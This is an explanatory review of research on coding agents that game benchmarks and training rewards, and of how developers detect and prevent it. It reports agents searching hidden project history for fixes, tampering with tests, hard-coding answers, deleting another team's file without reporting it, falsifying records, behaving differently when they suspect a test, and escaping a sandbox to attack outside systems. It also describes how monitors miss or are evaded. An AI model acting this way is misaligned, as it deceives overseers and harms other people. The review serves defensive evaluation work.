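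The largest reported effect on a familiar benchmark comes from Cursor, which used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Cursor sells coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in how customers compare coding models.

Retrieving a fix doesn't prove that the agent couldn't have written one. If an agent scores 70% and retrieves 63% of its passing solutions, it has solved at least 26% of the tasks on its own, and its success rate without retrieval could be anywhere from 26% to 70%. To narrow that range, evaluators have to block retrieval and run the test again. Gui (2026) notes in *Coding or Cheating?* that Cursor did this by closing off the web and the project's later history, and that the score fell substantially, which means some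 of the retrieved passes did depend on retrieval.

The most serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test.

### Unseen problems with no answers to find

Gui tested whether agents look for leaked answers even when there are none. The agents got 20 difficult tasks from a private collection, based on the large open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. They could read the code and propose a fix but not edit anything. They had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code from the environment.

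Eight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax made three attempts at each task, for 480 in all. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer on some tasks, and at least one model tried on all but two of the tasks. Agents typically began honestly and searched for the answer when they got stuck, first in the project's history, then in less accessible stored data, and finally across the rest of the computer. They found nothing, so the searches couldn't inflate their scores. The study includes failed attempts to game the test, which *ImpossibleBench* leaves out.

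Gui interprets the searches as a shortcut that models learned from training environments that leaked answers. This fits the training reports from Maco-RL and the Qwen developers described earlier, but Gui didn't test it, since the study didn't involve training models or comparing them before and after training. Some of the flagged behaviour is also ambiguous. An agent that lists the installed software libraries might be looking for a copy of the answer or checking what its code can use. Gui concedes this ambiguity for one task, repairing a build system.

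That task was the only one on which Claude Opus 4.8, the study's baseline, did anything that Gui's rules flagged. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's figure of 63% for a version of the same model. Different definitions explain some of the gap. Gui treats ordinary browsing of a project's history as honest, even if it reveals later changes, and counts only deliberate searches as cheating. If an agent came across a fix while browsing, its pass could therefore be invalid under NIST's standard without being flagged under Gui's. Cursor's agents also had more opportunity to cheat, because they could find real solutions and Gui's could not. Gui's study was also small, with only twenty tasks, and included no GPT models.

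### Gray Swan's tracker

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models, including the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

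Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent met the target by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The tracker therefore covers harmful shortcuts in ordinary work as well as attacks on graders.

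| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, each one accounts for 4 percentage points of the average. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. If it always cheated in that scenario, it would score 4%, and the average alone couldn't distinguish it from a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario.

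Small differences between models are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be chance, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it does business with the industry it ranks.

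An agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat more often in a group. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, in which they could see a shared record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

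### Why studies disagree about capability

Rogero describes the evidence as mixed on whether more capable models game tests more. *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally do, except among Claude models, where the newer ones cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cursor found the same general trend, except among GPT models. In *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller gaps.

The studies may have reached opposite results because they measure different things. Suppose a weak and a strong model each try to game 40% of the tasks they can't solve honestly, and the weak model's attempts work half the time while the strong model's work 90% of the time. On impossible tasks, the weak model games successfully in 20% of cases (0.4 × 0.5) and the strong one in 36%. Suppose also that the weak model can't honestly solve 60% of ordinary tasks and the strong one can't solve 20%. The weak model then games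 successfully on 12% of all ordinary tasks and the strong one on about 7%. The strong model looks worse on the impossible tasks and better on the ordinary ones, though both are equally willing to cheat.

In *SpecBench*, a more capable agent also makes fewer honest mistakes when combining features, which narrows the gap even if the amount of gaming stays the same. The choice of tasks matters too. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, harder versions of the tasks raised every model's exploit rate.

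Training also varies between developers and from one version to the next. Some of the most capable models available have Gray Swan's lowest scores, so greater capability doesn't make frequent gaming inevitable. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. All the actions were simulated, and AISI had switched off the safety filters that normally block such behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model, so the two results don't contradict each other. A trend across models from different companies reflects both capability and whatever each company did to discourage cheating.

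### When an agent recognises a test

A low gaming rate is reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose an agent games 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of an evaluation's tasks, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. If it suspects a test in only 1% of its real tasks, it will game almost 20% of them.

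OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies how models come to "metagame", or reason about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario as presented. For example, an agent might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Metagaming is broader than recognising a test, since an agent that behaves well only because it thinks it may be monitored is metagaming even if it believes its work is real.

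OpenAI traced this reasoning through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. At several points, it tested whether the model would follow its developers' intentions. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on difficult engineering tasks. It became more common even in settings where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

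Later safety training barely changed metagaming in one setting but greatly reduced it in another. When an agent faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have completed it, metagaming went from 62.1% of attempts before safety training to 58.3% in the released model. When an agent could falsify records to hide values above a permitted limit, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. If it had stopped writing them down, evaluators can't correct for metagaming by setting aside the attempts in which an agent mentions a test.

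But recognising a test doesn't always make an agent behave better. In several of OpenAI's settings, misbehaviour stayed common while metagaming increased. In one of Gui's runs, the DeepSeek agent reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the original fix might therefore still be stored somewhere, so it went looking for the fix. This means a test could also overstate how often such an agent would game tasks in real work.

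Records of real use provide a partial check on test results. OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's recent conversations with its coding agent, Codex. This was far below the rates in its test settings, though the models and detection methods differed. Rogero also cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both and judged nearly 2% of the sessions flagrant or highly consequential.

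## How developers keep metrics tied to the goal

Developers can remove an agent's opportunities to game a metric, make the metric harder to game, or detect gaming and respond to it. Every method has a drawback, such as extra computing, lost training tasks or correct solutions that a detector rejects by mistake.

### Closing loopholes before training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its agent models, describes how to keep the agent from finding the answers. Building a software project with the correct patch applied can leave traces of that patch. The developers therefore delete build logs, test outputs, leftover patches and compiled files, along with all later versions of the project. They also cut off network access, which removes a legitimate tool, since programmers routinely look things up online.

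A "hack agent" then searches the prepared environments for remaining leaks. The developers close the leaks it finds and rerun it until it can't find an exploit in any environment. It found many exploits that they had not seen during training. Because the agent could still miss exploits, Xiaomi also audited attempts throughout training. According to Xiaomi's own detection methods, gaming stayed below 2% of attempts, though even 1% would be 250 of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each training step.

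Hardening can sharply reduce gaming, as it did in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, but some shortcuts may still help agents pass. *The Verification Horizon* reports pass rates for a Qwen model after the team removed later versions of each project and restricted network access. Overall, 60% of attempts passed. The rate was lower, at 41%, among attempts that tampered with the test set-up, perhaps partly because agents tamper more on tasks they are already failing. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved a ready-made solution, but 72% of these passed.

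### Protecting and strengthening tests

Developers can keep tests and grading files outside an agent's sandbox so that the agent can't edit them or copy from them. But hiding every test deprives the agent of feedback that a programmer would use to find mistakes. As a compromise, *SpecBench* shows the agent some tests and hides others.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), which discusses metrics for people and organisations, warns that keeping a metric secret becomes less effective with use, because people can infer from their rewards what it measures. In reinforcement learning, each reward similarly carries some information about the hidden tests, so training can reinforce a wrong solution that passes them even if the agent never reads them.

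Protected tests can also be too weak. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical task whose tests used only the inputs 3 and 7, and the correct answer to both is 1. The agent learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15.

One remedy for gaming is to run several passing solutions on new inputs. If the solutions disagree, at least one is wrong, so the software can turn that input into a new test, using a reference solution to supply the answer. On 32 tasks with protected but sparse tests, this reduced gaming from 22.3% of attempts to 2.1%. *EvolveCoder* (2026) also strengthens tests through repeated adversarial refinement, and reports more stable training as a result.

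### Discarding tasks

Filtering out tasks whose tests don't match their instructions also removes some good ones. The Qwen Team's automated judge, described earlier, correctly classified 87.2% of the well-matched tasks, so filtering by its verdicts would discard about one in eight of them.

Discarding a task whenever a detector flags gaming is much riskier. When Lu and colleagues tried this, only 5 of 256 tasks remained after 55 training steps. Gaming averaged 44.6% of attempts over the run, compared with 36.9% when they did nothing. False alarms add up because the agent makes 16 attempts at each task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest passes, a task with 16 honest passes has a 56% chance of being discarded each time it comes up.

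Real gaming also appears earliest on hard tasks, where agents rarely succeed honestly. A filter that removes tasks when it detects gaming therefore tends to remove the ones a capable agent could learn most from. The remaining tasks may include some with exploits that the detector misses.

### Combining and varying metrics

For some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two rubric scores, one for the solution and one for how the agent worked:

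*R* = *t* × *s* × *b*.

Here *t* is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A passing repair with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, while a hard-coded answer that also passes but has scores of 0.1 and 0.2 earns 0.02. An attempt that fails the tests earns nothing, whatever its other scores. Multiplication therefore limits what an agent can gain by fooling the grader, but a correct solution still earns nothing if a faulty test rejects it.

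On Xiaomi's other coding tasks, a grader compares several attempts and shifts credit towards the better solutions among those that pass. It sets the reward to zero if it confirms that an agent used a leaked answer. Audits found that agents trained without this grader increasingly hid errors or relaxed validation to pass tests. Agents trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the scope of the request.

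Manheim points out that extra metrics help little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Adding exams in more subjects, for example, doesn't stop students from cheating. He also suggests choosing metrics or their weights at random, which makes gaming less predictable. Randomisation probably helps less with agents than with people. If training uses metric A half the time and metric B the other half, the agent's expected reward is the average of the two, so it has much the same incentive as if it were trained on that average.

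He also proposes choosing part of the metric after the work is finished. This can seem unfair to employees and delays their feedback, but those drawbacks matter less when developers test an agent. Developers can write new checks after training, when the agent can no longer adapt to them. As with any test set, they must also not use these checks to choose checkpoints, prompts or settings.

### Qwen's behaviour monitor

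The Qwen Team also monitors its agent's behaviour during reinforcement learning. For each attempt, the software logs the agent's commands, network accesses and version-control operations, the files it opened and edited, and its final patch. The monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that contains the published fix. Each entry specifies the evidence to look for, the leak it may indicate and how to respond.

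If an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the training software penalizes individual tokens, which reduces the reward for the shortcut. In principle, this can discourage the agent from looking up the fix without discouraging its sensible earlier steps as much.

The team updates the list of shortcuts throughout training. It periodically samples the current agent's attempts, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent reads them for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring ones to the list and uses the updated monitor in the next round.

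The table shows average results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. The last row is the sum of the first two.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without flagged behaviour ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The overall pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at that number would have preferred the agent trained without the monitor. The difference was even larger on SWE-bench Verified, where the overall pass rate fell from 77.8% to 65.7% while clean passes rose from 36.5% to 65.0%.

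However, "clean" only means that the same monitor flagged nothing. If the agent had switched to shortcuts that weren't on the list, passes it got that way would count as clean. The monitor may also have flagged some honest passes, since an agent can look at outside material and still work out the repair itself.

An independent check would run both agents on new tasks, in sealed environments that contain no published fixes, and grade them with hidden tests not used in training. Reviewers who don't know which agent made each attempt would also examine a random sample of unflagged passes, using their own definition of gaming. If they found no gaming in 300 passes, they could be 95% confident that the true rate among unflagged passes was below about 1%.

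*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows why a separate check is needed. Zhou and Tao trained a small model against two related monitors, three times each, changing only the random seed between runs with the same monitor. After every run, the median attempt had a monitor score of zero, but the share of attempts that gamed the tests ranged from 9% to 94% across the six runs.

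### The dispute over training against detectors

Penalising detected gaming can reduce it, but it can also backfire. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to conceal gaming rather than stop, according to Zhou and Tao. Developers could then lose both control over the behaviour and a useful warning sign.

Lu and colleagues compared several ways of responding to gaming, using Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They first trained it on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of gaming, then ran 160 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks with known loopholes. A separate auditor, never used for training, measured the results. The final column gives the share of 120 unseen tasks that the model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

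| Detector and response | Gaming during training | Unseen tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 36.90% | 21.7% |
| Judge reads reasoning and code, penalty | 39.55% | 24.2% |
| Judge reads code only, penalty | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| Software checks execution, penalty | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Software checks execution, attempt ignored | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Software checks execution, environment repaired | 0.06% | 46.7% |

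The penalty based on written reasoning did not reduce gaming, while the penalties based on code and its execution almost eliminated it. But the judge that read only the code wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, or about 86 for every exploit it caught, and the execution checks penalised some correct solutions for running too slowly.

Monitoring an agent's actions therefore avoids directly rewarding it for hiding its plans in its reasoning, and it worked well in this experiment. The underlying problem remains, because an agent can still learn actions that the monitor fails to recognise. Zhou and Tao also cite research in which penalising only outputs made written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training on a faulty reward can by itself make reasoning a poor guide to whether a model is gaming the reward, so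 leaving the reasoning unpenalised doesn't guarantee that it stays useful.

An agent's actions can also be harder to interpret without its reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results for language models that judged records of agents working at a command line. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of honest attempts, the judges caught 62% of gaming with the reasoning and 44% without it. If 200 of 10,000 attempts involved gaming, judges without the reasoning would catch 88 of them but also flag 490 honest attempts, so about 85% of their flags would be wrong.

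These problems are a reason to reserve some detectors for audit. If training never penalises an agent for triggering a detector, a low reading is better evidence that the agent has stopped gaming. The drawback is that training doesn't benefit from what the reserved detector could catch. The detector can also lose its independence if developers keep retraining an agent until it passes the audit. Repeated audits put much less pressure on the detector than using it as a reward would, since one of Lu and colleagues' training runs scored 40,960 attempts, whereas an audit might be used once for each finished version.

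A reasonable compromise is to use checks on actions and execution during training, and to reserve monitors of written reasoning and some separate behavioural tests for audit. Developers give up some control during training so that they keep evidence about whether the control worked.

### Repairing the environment instead of punishing the agent

The last row of the table shows a different use for a detector. In online environment repair, the software gives each attempt its usual reward, even if the attempt gamed the tests. If checks on the code's execution flag a passing attempt, a language model proposes a patch that closes the loophole for later attempts. The software accepts the patch only if it meets three conditions:

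- the task and the existing tests are still intact
- the flagged solution now fails
- known good solutions still pass.

The last two conditions protect against false alarms. If the flagged solution was correct, a valid patch shouldn't make it fail while letting equivalent solutions pass. In two training runs, the detector raised 448 false alarms, and the conditions blocked every resulting patch. Patches can also be reused in similar environments. In the run shown in the table, the language model wrote 11 patches, and copying them to similar projects secured all 256 training environments.

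The method doesn't immediately penalise a model when the detector catches an exploit, but that exploit stops working, while any the detector misses keep earning full reward. Over many rounds, training could therefore still favour exploits that are hard to detect.

Repairing a training environment late may stop an agent from gaming that environment but leave its tendency to game intact. Lu and colleagues took a model that already gamed 88.3% of attempts and began repairing its training environments. Gaming in the repaired environments fell to zero within two steps, but after 80 steps the model still gamed 85.7% of attempts at unseen tasks whose loopholes remained open.

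These results come from a small model that edited code in a single turn, not a long-running agent. The 20 runs covered nearly as many conditions, so most comparisons rest on one run per condition. The difference between repairing the environment and ignoring flagged attempts was 8 of 120 unseen tasks, which is weaker evidence than the very large reductions in gaming.

### Comparing penalties and screening

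*Steering RL Training* used Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function used to test its answers. Before training, the model gamed or tried to game the test in 0.09% of attempts. After training with no defence against this, it gamed the test in about 79% of attempts. The paper repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

The study compared two ways of handling flagged attempts: penalties, which reduced their reward, and screening, which left them out of the weight update. With a perfect detector, the final rate of gaming was near 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both models also solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole, though the reason was unclear.

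When detectors were imperfect, penalties usually prevented gaming better than screening did, but screening reduced programming performance slightly less. Gaming rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening can fail when it discards so many honest attempts that the few exploits it misses dominate the next update.

A penalty can fail if it is too small. Suppose a pass earns 1, a flagged exploit loses *c*, and the detector catches a fraction *q* of exploits. If honest attempts succeed with probability *p* and the detector never flags them by mistake, honest work has the higher average reward only when

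*p* > 1 − *qc*.

With a penalty of 1, the detector must catch more than 80% of exploits on a task that the agent solves honestly 20% of the time. If honest attempts succeed only 0.1% of the time, it must catch more than 99.9%. Doubling the penalty lowers these requirements to about 40% and 50%, but it also doubles the reward lost to each false alarm.

A detector's overall accuracy did not fully predict how well it worked. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it kept gaming at 0%. Penalties from a simulated detector with 90% accuracy left gaming at an average of 15%, because it took hold in one of the three runs. The kind of mistakes a detector makes can therefore matter more than the number. The study also tested inoculation prompting, which gave incomplete and highly variable protection against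 learning to game.

Results from one family of models may not apply to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and a secure verifier that reveals when a model has gamed the weaker verifiers. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn gaming unless the prompts asked them to look for exploits. After supervised training on examples of gaming, GPT-OSS 20B used about 25% of unfamiliar exploits without being asked to look for them, while Qwen 3 32B used fewer than 5%. The design of the environment also matters, since Qwen3-4B learned the loophole in *Steering RL Training* within about 100 steps.

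### Correcting a reward with human comparisons

When the reward itself is wrong, blocking individual exploits leaves the underlying fault in place. The method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, introduced earlier, instead adds a learned correction, *g*, to the original reward:

*r*<sub>new</sub> = *r*<sub>proxy</sub> + *g*.

If the original reward ranks attempt B above attempt A but a person prefers A, either raising A's reward or lowering B's could correct the order. The method favours lowering B's, because gaming usually exploits behaviour that the reward overrates. It also discourages corrections to pairs that the original reward already ranks properly. Both tendencies weaken over successive rounds, so the human comparisons can outweigh them if the original assumptions were wrong.

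The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a simple tomato-watering game. Within the number of comparisons they allowed, the method matched or outperformed every alternative that learned from comparisons, even when the reference policy had random weights.

However, the researchers generated the comparisons in these tests from the true reward, with some random error, rather than collecting them from people. Human judges can make the same mistake repeatedly, as in the robot claw example. In the insulin task, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so the repaired reward was still a proxy that an agent could over-optimise.

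### Whether verifiers must keep improving

The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as agents become more capable, and that verifiers must improve too. There is good evidence that developers should expect to revise a verifier during training. Xiaomi's hack agent found new weaknesses after each round of fixes. When Lu and colleagues repaired environments only before training, without copying patches from one environment to another, they fixed 9 of 256, and gaming later averaged 37.2%.

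This evidence does not show that every fixed verifier must eventually fail. Lu and colleagues secured 192 of the 256 environments before training by copying their initial patches to similar environments, and gaming averaged only 0.05%. That run may have been too short, or the model too small, to expose the remaining weaknesses. The Qwen Team compared training with an updated monitor to training with no monitor, but isolating the benefit of updating would also require testing a monitor with a fixed list of patterns.

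The team also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide every non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem rules out a universal checker but not a reliable one for a narrower task. For example, a verifier can require a program to come with a proof that it meets a formal specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains agents this way, but an agent can cheat by making the verifier assume what the agent was supposed to prove. A separate integrity audit rejects any solution that does this or changes the specification. Even with a sound proof, someone has to decide whether the specification describes what users want.

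Changing a verifier also makes scores harder to compare. A fall from 70% to 60% could mean that the agent got worse or that the new verifier catches more faulty solutions. Developers can tell which by scoring the old and new agents with both verifiers.

Each new verifier also needs checking. The Qwen Team checked its judge of whole programs, described earlier, against the projects' original tests. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best program in 70.4% of small groups and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 54.5%. Those tests are imperfect, so agreement with them can't show that the judge catches problems they miss. In the team's training experiment, the same model wrote and judged the programs, so it might have overlooked its own typical mistakes.

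Developers can catch some verifier errors by keeping a collection of known exploits and varied correct solutions, including ones that earlier verifiers wrongly rejected. A new verifier should reject all the exploits and accept all the correct solutions. To look for undiscovered exploits, people who did not build the verifier need to review fresh attempts, including ones it approved. Developers also need to keep some of these reviewers' judgements out of the next round of tuning.
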